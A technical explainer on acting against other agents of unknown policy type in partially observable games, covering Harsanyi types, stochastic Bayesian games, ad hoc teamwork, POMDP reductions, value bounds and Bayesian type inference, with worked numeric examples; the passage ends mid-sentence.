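# Acting without knowing who you face: hidden policy types in partially observable multi-agent games

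## The game, the controlled agent and the hidden types of the others

In game theory and in reinforcement learning, the field in which programs learn by trial and reward, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a trading program. When several agents act in the same environment, each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. An agent can usually see some of the others' actions, such as a teammate running down the wing or a competitor cutting a price. It does not see the rule by which the others choose their actions, and its own best action often depends on that rule.

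The controlled agent is the one whose behaviour a designer chooses or trains. All the rest are called other agents, whether they are teammates, rivals or neither. The formal treatment combines a game in which every agent observes the situation incompletely with the economist John Harsanyi's notion of a type, a private fact about a player that determines how it behaves. These two ideas developed separately.

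### A game that each agent sees in part

The game is a partially observable stochastic game, meaning that each agent may see only part of the situation and that chance helps determine how it changes. The usual reference in artificial intelligence is *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example small enough to compute by hand, in which a victim lies behind one of two doors and two rescuers must each enter a door without talking to each other.

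| Piece of the game | Meaning | In the rescue game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | The decision-makers | Two rescuers; rescuer 1 is the controlled agent |
| States | The possible situations of the world | Victim behind the left or the right door, with equal probability |
| Actions | What each agent can do; one action from every agent makes a joint action | Enter left or enter right |
| Transition function | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action | Idle here, because the game ends after one step |
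| Observation function | The probability of what each agent perceives, given the state and the last joint action | Each rescuer gets a private signal, "left" or "right", correct with probability 0.8 |
| Reward functions | A number for each agent, given the state and the joint action | Both get 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, −20 if they split up |

An episode is one run of the game from start to finish. It begins in a randomly chosen state. Each agent receives its own observation, all agents act at the same time, they receive rewards, and the state changes. In a longer game, these steps repeat.

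At step t, the controlled agent's history h = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ) contains everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. Some papers, such as *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), also include past rewards, which can reveal what another agent did. For example, a rescuer that learns the score was −20 knows that its partner took the other door.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history, written π(a | h). When a rescuer acts, its history is a single signal, so there are only four policies without randomness: always left, always right, follow the signal, or do the opposite. The return is the sum of an agent's rewards over the episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Write ρ for the policy of the other agents. The controlled agent's expected return is then

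J(π, ρ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

and a best response to ρ is any policy π that makes J(π, ρ) as large as possible. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for work on unfamiliar teammates, takes the best response as the reference point for each fixed teammate.

Suppose rescuer 1 gets the signal "right". If rescuer 2 always enters left, going left is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6, while going right always splits the pair and scores −20. Rescuer 1 should therefore go left, against its own evidence. If rescuer 2 always enters right, going right is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. If rescuer 2 follows its own signal, right is again the better door, but it is worth only −0.4 because the two signals disagree about a third of the time and each split scores −20.

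Even if rescuer 1 knows that rescuer 2 follows its own signal, it doesn't know which door rescuer 2 will enter, because it never sees that signal. Garrido-Merchán states the general point that an agent acting alongside another needs more than a belief about the state of the world (a probability for each possible state), which is enough for a good decision when it acts alone. It must also allow for the other agent's history, because the other's next action depends on that history.

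### Harsanyi's random draw

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two firms that compete on price, neither of which knows the other's costs. Firm 1's price depends on what it expects firm 2's costs to be, on what it thinks firm 2 expects firm 1's costs to be, and so on without end. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of such games.

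Harsanyi added a lottery before the first move that assigns each player a type, which for the firms consists of costs, finances and knowledge about the rival. Every player knows the odds of the lottery and sees its own type but no one else's. The players now all know the rules and are uncertain only about the outcome of a chance event, as when they can't see an opponent's cards, and game theorists already had tools for that. In Harsanyi's terms, this turns a game of incomplete information into a game of complete but imperfect information. He also described the lottery as chance picking the players themselves from populations of candidates with different attributes, which is close to the position of a designer who does not know whom the agent will meet.

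A player's best action can depend on how likely each type of opponent is, even when the opponent it actually faces stays the same. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a firm that already holds a market chooses whether to fight a newcomer, who is strong with probability 0.6 and otherwise weak. Fighting earns the firm −1 against a strong newcomer and 2 against a weak one, and giving way earns 1 in either case. If both types enter, fighting earns 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 on average, so the firm gives way. It would fight if the probability of a strong newcomer were below one third.

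Harsanyi's construction requires all players to derive their beliefs from one distribution that they all know. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) report in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that this was the controversial part of the theory when it was new, citing a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten. The requirement is less of an obstacle for someone designing a single agent, because only that agent's beliefs matter. The probabilities are then the designer's estimate of how likely the agent is to face each type, and that estimate can be wrong.

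### State, payoffs and policy

Harsanyi reduced every kind of incomplete information to ignorance about payoffs. For an agent that does not know who it faces, distinguishing three unknowns is more useful: the state of the world, the other agent's payoffs and the other agent's policy. In the rescue game, any one of these can be unknown while the other two are known.

The first kind of uncertainty is about the state. Rescuer 1 knows that both rescuers earn the same reward and that rescuer 2 always enters left, but it does not know where the victim is. Its signal gives it information about the victim's location, and it has nothing left to learn about its partner.

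Suppose now that a lamp hangs over the victim's door, so both rescuers know the state, and that rescuer 1 knows rescuer 2 will enter whichever door is lit. Rescuer 1 does not know whether rescuer 2 is rewarded for saving victims or only for opening lit doors. Entering the lit door is rescuer 1's best response in either case, because another agent's payoffs affect the controlled agent's return only through the other agent's actions.

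In a version of the game that hides only rescuer 2's policy, the lamp stays but hangs over the right-hand door, and rescuer 1 knows that both earn the original shared reward. Rescuer 2 may enter the lit door, or it may enter the left door out of habit, whatever the lamp shows. If rescuer 1 goes right, it earns 10 with the first kind of partner and −20 with the second. If it goes left, it earns −20 with the first and −10 with the second. Rescuer 1 knows where the victim is and what its partner gains from a rescue, but it cannot tell which door to take without knowing which kind of partner it has.

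A partner's policy can be hard to predict even when the partner is competent and its payoffs are known. Garrido-Merchán gives a simple example in which two agents score 1 if they send the same symbol and 0 if they do not. One training run ends with both agents always sending 0, and another ends with both always sending 1. Each pair plays optimally, but an agent from the first run paired with an agent from the second scores 0.

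Hidden payoffs matter when they help predict actions. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) studies teammates who pursue different goals. An agent can achieve some goals alone, but others need a teammate, so whether a joint goal is worth attempting depends on whether a teammate would also gain from it.

### The stochastic Bayesian game

Harsanyi's original games have types but no changing state. In *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2013) added states and time to define the stochastic Bayesian game. The game has a transition function and a set of states, including an initial state and terminal states that end the game. Each player i has a set of actions, a set of possible types, a payoff function and a strategy. The payoff function uᵢ(s, a, θᵢ) depends on the state, the joint action and the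 player's own type θᵢ. The strategy πᵢ(H, aᵢ, θᵢ) is a policy with the type as an extra input. A type distribution gives the probability of each assignment of types to players.

Albrecht and colleagues set out one step of the game in this order:

1. The type distribution produces a type for every player, and each player learns only its own.
2. Each player chooses an action, with the probabilities that its strategy gives for the history so far and its type.
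3. Each player receives its payoff, and the game moves to the next state.

The steps repeat until the game reaches a terminal state. A type covers both what a player wants and how it acts. Albrecht and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a black-box program that takes in the history and returns a probability for each action. A type can therefore include a procedure that learns as the game goes on.

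Because types are drawn at the start of every step, a player's type can change during the game. Albrecht and colleagues call a type distribution pure if a single assignment of types has probability 1, so that each player keeps one type throughout, and mixed otherwise. In the 2015 long version of their paper, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also let the probabilities change over time. At a public science exhibition in London in 2012, 241 visitors played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against their programs. A mixed distribution allowed for people who switch between several simple ways of playing.

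Whether an opponent's type is fixed or redrawn each round determines how much past behaviour reveals about future behaviour. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be an "always rock" type or an "always paper" type. If the type is fixed, seeing rock once is enough to predict every later throw, but if the type is redrawn at random each round, the next throw is still equally likely to be rock or paper.

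In most current work, the other agent's type is drawn once and then stays fixed. *ReCollab* (2025), which describes a system that uses a language model to recognise teammates, has one controlled agent and one teammate. The teammate's policy is drawn from a finite set of types for each episode, and the controlled agent does not see the draw. The game is also partially observable, so the controlled agent has only its own observations, whereas the history in the stochastic Bayesian game contains the true states and everybody's actions. Formally, chance draws an index k, the policy identity, with probability p(k) at the start of an episode, and the other agent follows policy ρₖ until the end.

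### Ad hoc teamwork and fixed policies

The best-known version of the problem is ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with teammates without prior coordination. Peter Stone and colleagues proposed it as a formal challenge in 2010. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions that define it. First, the agents have had no chance to agree on roles or signals or to train together. Second, the designer's agent cannot change its teammates' policies, though its actions may influence what they do. Third, all the agents share an objective, though some may also have private aims, such as a footballer's goal bonus. The standard illustration is a drop-in match among strangers, and RoboCup, the robot football competition, has held such a contest.

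Ad hoc teamwork is a special case because the agents share an objective, while hidden policies are just as much of a problem with rivals. It is also harder than Harsanyi's setting, where players know every possible type and its probability, because Albrecht and Ramamoorthy stipulate that the ad hoc agent knows neither. The designer therefore has to choose a set of types by guesswork or from experience. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the problem to larger teams in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*. They draw each episode's team at random from a pool of controlled agents and a pool of uncontrolled ones, so the number of uncontrolled agents also varies.

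Assuming that the other agents' policies are fixed during an episode simplifies most of the analysis. The assumption holds except where the analysis covers agents that conceal their type or form beliefs about the controlled agent's beliefs. A fixed policy can still react. In Mirsky and colleagues' example of flocking, each member of the flock follows one unchanging rule but turns when the controlled agent turns. A known, fixed policy can be treated as part of the environment, which leaves a problem with a single decision-maker. Garrido-Merchán notes that this treatment is exact while the other agents' policies stay fixed and fails once they are learning at the same time.

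### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma has no hidden state or payoffs, so it isolates the effect of a hidden policy. Each of the two players either cooperates or defects. Each cell of the payoff table lists the controlled agent's payoff first.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Controlled agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

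An agent earns exactly 1 more in a round by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other agent does. But each agent gets 0 if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. In the iterated version, the same two agents play repeated rounds, and both see every past move.

In a ten-round game without discounting, the best response to an agent that always cooperates is to defect every time, for a return of 20. Constant defection is also the best response to an agent that always defects, but the return is 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the controlled agent's previous move, so its policy is fixed even though its moves vary. The best response to it is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, for a return of 9 + 2 = 11. Constant defection against tit-for-tat earns 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

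## Why policy identity cannot enter the agent's decisions, and what that costs

In one ten-round game, two agents each choose Left or Right at the same time, and the controlled agent earns 1 whenever the choices match. Before the first round, a fair coin flip decides whether the other agent will always play Left or always play Right. When the controlled agent makes its first choice, it has observed nothing that differs between the two cases, so it must play Left with the same probability in both.

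The controlled agent plays π(a | h), never π(a | h, k), where h is its history and k is the policy identity. It therefore chooses each action with the same probability in any two situations that gave it the same history, however different the other agents are. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, states the general rule that an action can depend on past observations and actions but not on hidden states.

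The agent's behaviour can still vary with k indirectly. In round 2 of the matching game, an agent that saw the other play Left can play Left too, and from then on its moves follow k exactly. It may also use anything it computes from its history, such as a belief about k or the contents of a neural network's memory. How much the rule restricts the agent therefore depends on what the history contains. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the environment determines what each observation includes, and that observations may or may not include the other agents' actions.

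### Why the identity is missing

Formally, a designer could add k to the controlled agent's observations, which would make a different game. In practice, k is unavailable for several separate reasons.

A policy covers far more situations than one game can show. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the other agent could face 1,023 different sequences of past moves by the controlled agent, from the empty sequence before round 1 to any of 512 sequences before round 10. A deterministic policy fixes a move for each of them. One game shows ten of these moves and leaves the other 1,013 unknown, so 2¹⁰¹³ different deterministic policies fit any complete record of play.

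An agent's sensors detect the effects of other agents' actions, not the policies that produced them. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) explicitly assumes that agents cannot observe each other's models directly. In its example, two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. An agent that listens hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. With 90% accuracy, it also hears a creak if the other agent has opened a door, or silence if it has not. A creak is therefore imperfect evidence that the other agent opened a door, and that action is itself imperfect evidence of the agent's policy.

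An identity label from training is also useless with a new partner. If a designer numbers the training partners 1 to 10 and feeds the number to the policy, there is no correct number for an eleventh partner. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) test this situation in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, where the training partners come from reinforcement learning and the test partners follow hand-written rules.

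Finally, a designer who has the labels may withhold them so that the trained policy can run without them. For instance, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, specify that the controlled agent has no access to k during training or afterwards.

### Turning the game into a single-agent problem

A designer can treat the other agent as part of the environment even without knowing its policy, as long as that policy stays fixed. The controlled agent then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent acts on a state it observes only imperfectly. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

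If the other agent follows a single known policy ρₖ, its choice is a chance event whose probabilities depend on its own history, g, which the controlled agent cannot see. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, therefore include g in the hidden state along with the state of the world, s. They place no restriction on the other agent's policy, which may even be a learning algorithm.

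To allow for an unknown policy, add the index k as well. The hidden state is now x = (s, g, k). Suppose the controlled agent takes action a, the other agent takes action b, the world moves to s′, and the other agent then observes z. The new hidden state is x′ = (s′, g′, k′), where g′ is g with b and z added at the end. Its probability is

P(x′ | x, a) = ρₖ(b | g) · T(s′ | s, a, b) · O(z | s′, a, b) if k′ = k, and 0 otherwise.

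The three factors are the other agent's choice, the world's response and the other agent's next observation. The condition k′ = k keeps the policy identity constant through the episode. The remaining pieces follow from the original game:

- At the start, the probability of each combination of s and k is the probability of that starting state times p(k). The other agent's history contains at most its first observation.
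- The controlled agent observes o with probability O(o, z | s′, a, b) / O(z | s′, a, b). The division is there because z already belongs to the new hidden state. If the two agents' observation errors are independent, the fraction is just the probability of o given s′, a and b.
- The expected reward is the sum of ρₖ(b | g) · R(s, a, b) over the other agent's possible actions b.

The product of these probabilities along any course of play is the same as in the original game, and the controlled agent receives the same observations and rewards. Every policy π(a | h) therefore has the same expected return in both problems, so a policy that is optimal in one is optimal in the other. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) proves the equivalence this way for opponents that remember a limited number of past rounds.

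In the rescue game, suppose rescuer 2 has one of three policies: always enter left, always enter right, or follow its signal. Rescuer 1 sees only its own signal. The hidden state consists of the victim's door, rescuer 2's signal and rescuer 2's policy, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the game. If the other agent has two actions and two possible observations per step, it can have over a million histories after ten steps. Oliehoek and colleagues compare the full calculation to carrying a table with someone while reasoning about how that person's brain works and every image they see. They call the approach infeasible in general and look for smaller summaries of how the other agents affect the controlled one.

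### When only the identity is hidden

The problem is simpler if the controlled agent sees the state of the world and the other agent's choice depends on nothing else. The private history g then drops out, and for each k the game becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, one whose state the agent sees. Its transition probabilities are

Pₖ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ρₖ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

One of these processes is drawn at random at the start of the episode, and the agent never learns which. This is a latent Markov decision process, which Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) define in *RL for Latent MDPs* as a set of processes with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities and rewards. The policy maps the history of states, actions and rewards to an action.

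The other agent may have some memory, as long as the controlled agent sees what it remembers. Tit-for-tat depends on the controlled agent's last move, so adding that move to the visible state satisfies this condition. The rescue game does not satisfy it, because rescuer 2 may act on a signal that rescuer 1 never sees. Neither does Jing and colleagues' cooking game, because each cook has a restricted field of view.

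The simplification also does not apply if the other agent can change policy during the episode. *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, 2024) handles that case by replacing the condition k′ = k with a table of switching probabilities, and the result is still a POMDP. The paper applies the model to records of furniture assembly and cataract surgery, where the controlled agent tries to anticipate the next tool or action. The method predicts it with up to 40% accuracy from more than 30 options.

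Not knowing the opponent's policy makes even the simplified problem much harder to solve. Zhu and Lin show that if the policy is known and uses only the last K rounds, some best response also needs only those rounds. If the agent knows only that the policy belongs to a set of such policies, the best response may need a memory with no fixed limit, because evidence about which one it is can come from any earlier round.

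Zhu and Lin also prove a converse, that any latent Markov decision process can be rewritten as a game against an opponent of unknown type. In the simplest construction, the opponent has one action for each process and always plays the one that matches its type. Finding the best response to an unknown type is therefore as hard as solving latent Markov decision processes in general. Kwon and colleagues report that exact planning in these processes is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. This is true even when the designer knows every process in the set, and learning them from experience adds further difficulty.

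### Three values in order

Comparing three expected returns shows how much reward the agent loses because its decisions cannot depend on policy identity. As before, J(π, ρₖ) is the controlled agent's expected return from policy π against ρₖ, and p(k) is the probability of meeting ρₖ.

V_known = Σₖ p(k) · max_π J(π, ρₖ)

V_hidden = max_π Σₖ p(k) · J(π, ρₖ)

V_blind = the same maximum as V_hidden, but only over policies that ignore history

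A policy that ignores history sets its action probabilities for every round in advance. For a single decision-maker facing fixed policies, V_known ≥ V_hidden ≥ V_blind.

Any policy π that the agent could follow without knowing k earns at most as much against each ρₖ as a best response to ρₖ does. Averaging over k with weights p(k) shows that the average return of π is at most V_known. This includes the best such π, so V_hidden ≤ V_known. The second inequality, V_blind ≤ V_hidden, holds because an agent that can use its history can also ignore it, so V_blind is a maximum over a subset of the policies allowed for V_hidden.

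The same comparison appears in operations research, where a planner must often choose before learning which of several scenarios is real. *Multi-objective stochastic linear programming with recourse and flexible decision making* (2024) turns the informed problem into the uninformed one by requiring the early decision to be the same in all scenarios. Here, the corresponding constraint is that the agent use the same policy π for every k. The difference V_known − V_hidden is the expected value of perfect information, the most expected return the agent should give up to learn k before the game starts.

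The proof assumes that the other agents follow the same policies ρₖ whether or not the controlled agent knows k. If they would behave differently on finding out that it knows k, the first inequality can fail, and knowing k can leave the controlled agent worse off.

### The matching game, round by round

In the matching game, the three values are 10, 9.5 and 5.

| Controlled agent's information | Round 1 | Rounds 2 to 10 | Expected total |
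| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows k | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Does not know k, but sees each move | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Sees neither moves nor payoffs until the end | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

An agent that knows k matches in every round. An agent that does not know k plays Left in round 1 with some probability q, and its chance of a match is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ whatever q is. After it sees the other agent's move, it knows the type and matches in the nine remaining rounds. It could also learn the type by seeing its own payoff, since a payoff of 0 after playing Left means the other agent played Right.

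If the agent sees neither moves nor payoffs until the end, it knows no more in later rounds than in the first, so its expected total is 5. It can play Left throughout and score either 10 or 0, or alternate and score exactly 5, but it cannot raise the average.

The agent thus loses half a point by not knowing the type at the start, and another 4.5 by being unable to learn it. With n rounds, the three values are n, n − ½ and n/2, so only the second loss grows with the length of the game. Both losses shrink if one type is more likely than the other. If the other agent has a 0.9 probability of being the type that plays Left, the values are 10, 9.9 and 9.

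Kwon and colleagues bound how much an agent can lose by relying on the present state alone. With M equally likely processes and rewards that are never negative, the best such policy earns at least 1/M of what the best history-dependent policy earns. The agent can pick the process with the highest best-response value and always act as if it were in that one. It will be right with probability 1/M, which is enough for the guarantee. In the matching game the state never changes, so a policy that uses only the state ignores history. The guarantee is 9.5 / 2 = 4.75, slightly below the actual value of 5.

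A designer might also try to remove k by averaging the types into a single policy. In this game, the average is an opponent that tosses a fair coin every round. Every policy earns 5 against that opponent, so the averaged model gives the agent no reason to copy the move it has just seen. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make the same criticism of models that treat other agents as noise in the environment, because an agent using such a model cannot revise its view of the others as it interacts with them.

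Zhu and Lin prove that averaging leaves the return unchanged in a repeated game if the opponent's possible policies all ignore the past. However, their calculation assumes that the controlled agent uses the same action probabilities in every round. The matching game shows that the result does not extend to an agent that learns from its history. Averaging is correct if the opponent independently draws a new policy each round.

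### An upper bound that may be out of reach

V_known averages the returns of several best-response policies, one for each k, and the controlled agent may have no single policy that achieves them all. To be certain of scoring 10 in the matching game, it would have to start with Left against one type and Right against the other, although its history is empty in both cases. V_known is therefore an upper bound on the average return the agent can achieve. The agent can reach this bound only if one policy π(a | h) is a best response to every type it might meet.

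Sometimes a single policy is a best response to every policy the other agent might have. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, constant defection is a best response both to an agent that always cooperates and to one that always defects. If the two are equally likely, the controlled agent's expected return is (20 + 0) / 2 = 10, whether or not it knows which it faces. *Who Needs to Know?* (2023) groups the policies of other agents into classes that have the same best responses. Within a class, knowing k does not increase the best achievable return.

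The rescue game with a lamp over the right-hand door is the opposite case. Suppose rescuer 2 is equally likely to enter the lit door or to enter left out of habit. If rescuer 1 knew which, it would earn 10 or −10, for an average of 0. Without knowing, it averages (10 − 20) / 2 = −5 by going right and (−20 − 10) / 2 = −15 by going left, so the best it can do is −5. History doesn't help, because the game ends after one step.

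Planning programs often use such bounds on purpose, because an informed problem is much easier to solve. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes one that averages the fully informed values of the possible states, weighted by the agent's belief. A tighter version, QMDP, assumes the agent acts once under uncertainty and sees everything afterwards. For the matching game it gives 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, which is correct if the agent sees the other's moves. If the agent sees nothing until the end, QMDP still gives 9.5, but the true value is 5.

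A program that uses such a bound to choose actions can choose badly. In an example from *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025), an agent can guess its hidden state or take another action first, and the best achievable value is 0.5. QMDP assumes that the other action will reveal the state and that a correct guess will follow, so it values that action at the discount factor γ. It therefore ranks the action above guessing, even though the action never reveals the state.

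V_known exceeds the achievable value by an amount that varies by problem. *Modeling and Optimizing Resource Allocation Decisions through Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* (2020) measured this difference for a planner who does not know which of 200 possible models is correct. It averaged 7.88% of the value of the planner's solution and was below 2% in some settings. That planner is uncertain about model parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about unknown opponents, whose policies can require entirely different responses.

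Using history may also fail to help in practice, because the ordering compares the best policies of each kind and an algorithm may not find them. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) considers decision problems with several possible models, where history-dependent policies can in principle earn more reward than policies that use only the current state and time step. In its experiments, the history-dependent policies that existing algorithms found did worse than the simpler policies from its own method.

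## Inferring the type from the agent's own history

In the matching game, one move reveals the other agent's type, because each type always plays its own side. In most games, several types could have made the same move, so the move only makes some types more likely than others. The controlled agent can track these probabilities with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief after each observation.

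### When the agent sees every move

Write μ(k) for the probability that the agent currently gives to type k. Suppose that the agent can see the other agent's whole history g, and that the other agent now takes action b. The update takes three steps:

1. Start from μ(k), which before the first move is the prior probability p(k).
2. Multiply it by ρₖ(b | g), the probability that type k takes action b after that history.
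3. Divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

As a formula,

μ′(k) = μ(k) · ρₖ(b | g) / Σⱼ μ(j) · ρⱼ(b | g)

The agent's own actions are not evidence about the type k. The agent chooses them from its history without knowing k, so their probability given that history is the same for every type and cancels in Bayes' rule.

In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, suppose the other agent is equally likely to be a tit-for-tat player or a constant defector. It makes its intended move with probability 0.9 and the opposite move otherwise. Tit-for-tat intends to cooperate in round 1, so it cooperates with probability 0.9, and the constant defector cooperates with probability 0.1. If the controlled agent sees cooperation, multiplying each type's prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for tit-for-tat and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the defector, so the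 belief in tit-for-tat rises to 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. If the controlled agent also cooperated in round 1, a second cooperation from the other agent raises that belief to 0.99, while a defection in round 2 returns it to 0.5.

The strength of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under two types, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. After the controlled agent cooperates, a cooperation by the other agent adds ln 9 ≈ 2.20 nats in favour of tit-for-tat, and a defection subtracts the same amount. If the other agent is playing tit-for-tat and the controlled agent keeps cooperating, the expected evidence is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 ≈ 1.76 nats per round. After the controlled agent defects, both types intend to defect, so the other agent's next move is no evidence of its type.

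### When the agent sees only its own observations

An agent that cannot see the other's actions knows neither b nor g, so it cannot do the multiplication in step 2. It needs a belief μ(s, g, k) over every combination of world state, private history and type. After it takes action a and observes o, it updates this belief as follows:

1. For each combination of s, g and k, consider every action b that the other agent might have taken, and multiply by ρₖ(b | g).
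2. For each of those actions, consider every state s′ to which the world might have moved, and multiply by T(s′ | s, a, b).
3. For each of those states, consider every observation z that the other agent might have received, and multiply by O(o, z | s′, a, b), the probability that the two agents observe o and z.
4. Add up all the terms that belong to type k, and divide by the total over all types.

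With η as the number that makes the results add up to 1, the new probability of type k is

μ′(k) = η · Σ_s Σ_g Σ_b Σ_s′ Σ_z μ(s, g, k) · ρₖ(b | g) · T(s′ | s, a, b) · O(o, z | s′, a, b)

For the next round, the agent has to store the separate terms, not just these totals, with b and z added to the private history in each, because the other agent's next action depends on that history. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi derive the same update within a wider framework, in which the other agent may also hold beliefs about the controlled one. They prove that the full belief summarises everything in the agent's past observations that matters for its decisions.

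The agent needs a separate probability for every combination of type, state and the other agent's private history. The number of possible histories multiplies at every step, and the computation grows with it. If there are several other agents, the agent must consider every combination of their histories. Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter (2023) state in *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* that the space of beliefs grows exponentially with both the planning horizon and the number of agents.

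In the prisoner's dilemma example, the sum has only two terms in round 1. Suppose the controlled agent sees the other's move only through a sensor that is right 80% of the time. Its payoffs must also be hidden, because a cooperator's payoff of 1 or −1 would reveal the other's move. The sensor shows cooperation if the other agent cooperated and the sensor was right, or if the other agent defected and the sensor was wrong. The probability of this reading is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for tit-for-tat and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 for the constant defector. One reading of "cooperate" therefore raises the belief in tit-for-tat to 0.74, compared with 0.90 if the agent saw the move directly.

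The expected evidence falls from 1.76 to 0.50 nats per round, a larger drop than these beliefs might suggest, so the agent needs about 3.5 times as many rounds to become equally confident.

| What the agents see | Chance of "cooperate" from tit-for-tat / constant defector | Belief in tit-for-tat after one "cooperate" | Expected evidence per round | Rounds to reach odds of 99 to 1 at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
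| Both see every move | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.76 nats | 2.6 |
| The controlled agent has the 80% sensor | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.50 nats | 9.2 |
| Both have such a sensor | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.32 nats | 14.2 |

The last row applies from round 2 onwards, when tit-for-tat starts to react to its observations. It misreads a cooperation one time in five and then intends to defect, so it actually cooperates with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Because the controlled agent's own sensor is also noisy, the agent observes cooperation with probability 0.64. The calculation is manageable because tit-for-tat uses only its latest observation. A type that reacted to everything it had seen would require the full sum over private histories.

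Poker players face the same problem whenever a hand ends without the cards being shown. In *Bayes' Bluff* (2012), Southey, Bowling and colleagues infer an opponent's strategy both from these hands and from those that end in a showdown. When the cards are revealed at a showdown, the probability of the opponent's play is the product of its action probabilities. If either player folds, the program has to sum that product over all the cards the opponent could have held. In Texas hold'em, there are 990 possibilities once all five shared cards are on the table. The program also has to learn quickly, since a match against a person may last only two or three hundred hands.

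*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) shows the difficulty in a much smaller game. The opponent receives a king or a jack with equal probability and bets either $10 or $1. If the program sees the card after each hand, it can count how often the opponent makes each bet with each card. If it never sees the card, it doesn't know whether to add a $10 bet to the king's count or the jack's, so it must keep a weighted mixture of all the counts that fit the bets so far.

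Southey and colleagues thought an exact calculation was possible for a common family of priors but would take a lot of computation. They instead drew sample strategies from the prior and weighted each by how well it explained the observed hands. Ganzfried and Sun found no justification in earlier work for the claim that an exact calculation was possible, and they supplied an algorithm themselves. It is fast in their small game even after many observations, although rounding errors can then become a problem.

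For larger games, Schwartz and colleagues use a particle filter, which approximates the full belief with a collection of guesses. Each guess specifies a state, a policy for the other agents, and those agents' private histories. The program simulates the guesses forward and favours those that agree with what the agent observes. Their largest test had four agents and about 10¹⁴ states, far too many to list. The method still assumes that the other agents' policies come from a known set with known prior probabilities.

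### Product, sum and correlated posteriors

The update so far multiplies the evidence from different rounds, which is correct if the other agent keeps one type. Albrecht and colleagues compare the resulting belief, called the product posterior, with two alternatives for games that draw new types every round. They ask when each posterior matches the probabilities with which the game assigns types. Their results require that the agent's type set include every true type and that the agent see all states and actions. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) states the second assumption explicitly.

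If types are fixed and the prior rules none of them out, the product posterior's predictions of future play become arbitrarily accurate, but the agent may never learn the type. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, the other player cooperates as long as the controlled agent does. After the agent defects, the other player starts defecting forever with probability 0.1 if it is one type and 0.5 if it is the other. Once it starts, both types always defect, so the agent can predict every move but gets no more evidence about the type. If the agent's first defection triggers this and the two types were equally likely at the start, the belief in the 0.5 type stays at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

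The product posterior can fail if the type changes between rounds. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the game picks between them at random each round. Once the agent has seen both actions, each type has given probability zero to one of them, so both products are zero and Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero.

The sum posterior scores a type by adding the probabilities it gave to the observed actions. In this example, each type's score is the number of rounds in which its action appeared, so the belief approaches one half for each. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the true type distribution if two averages go to zero over time:

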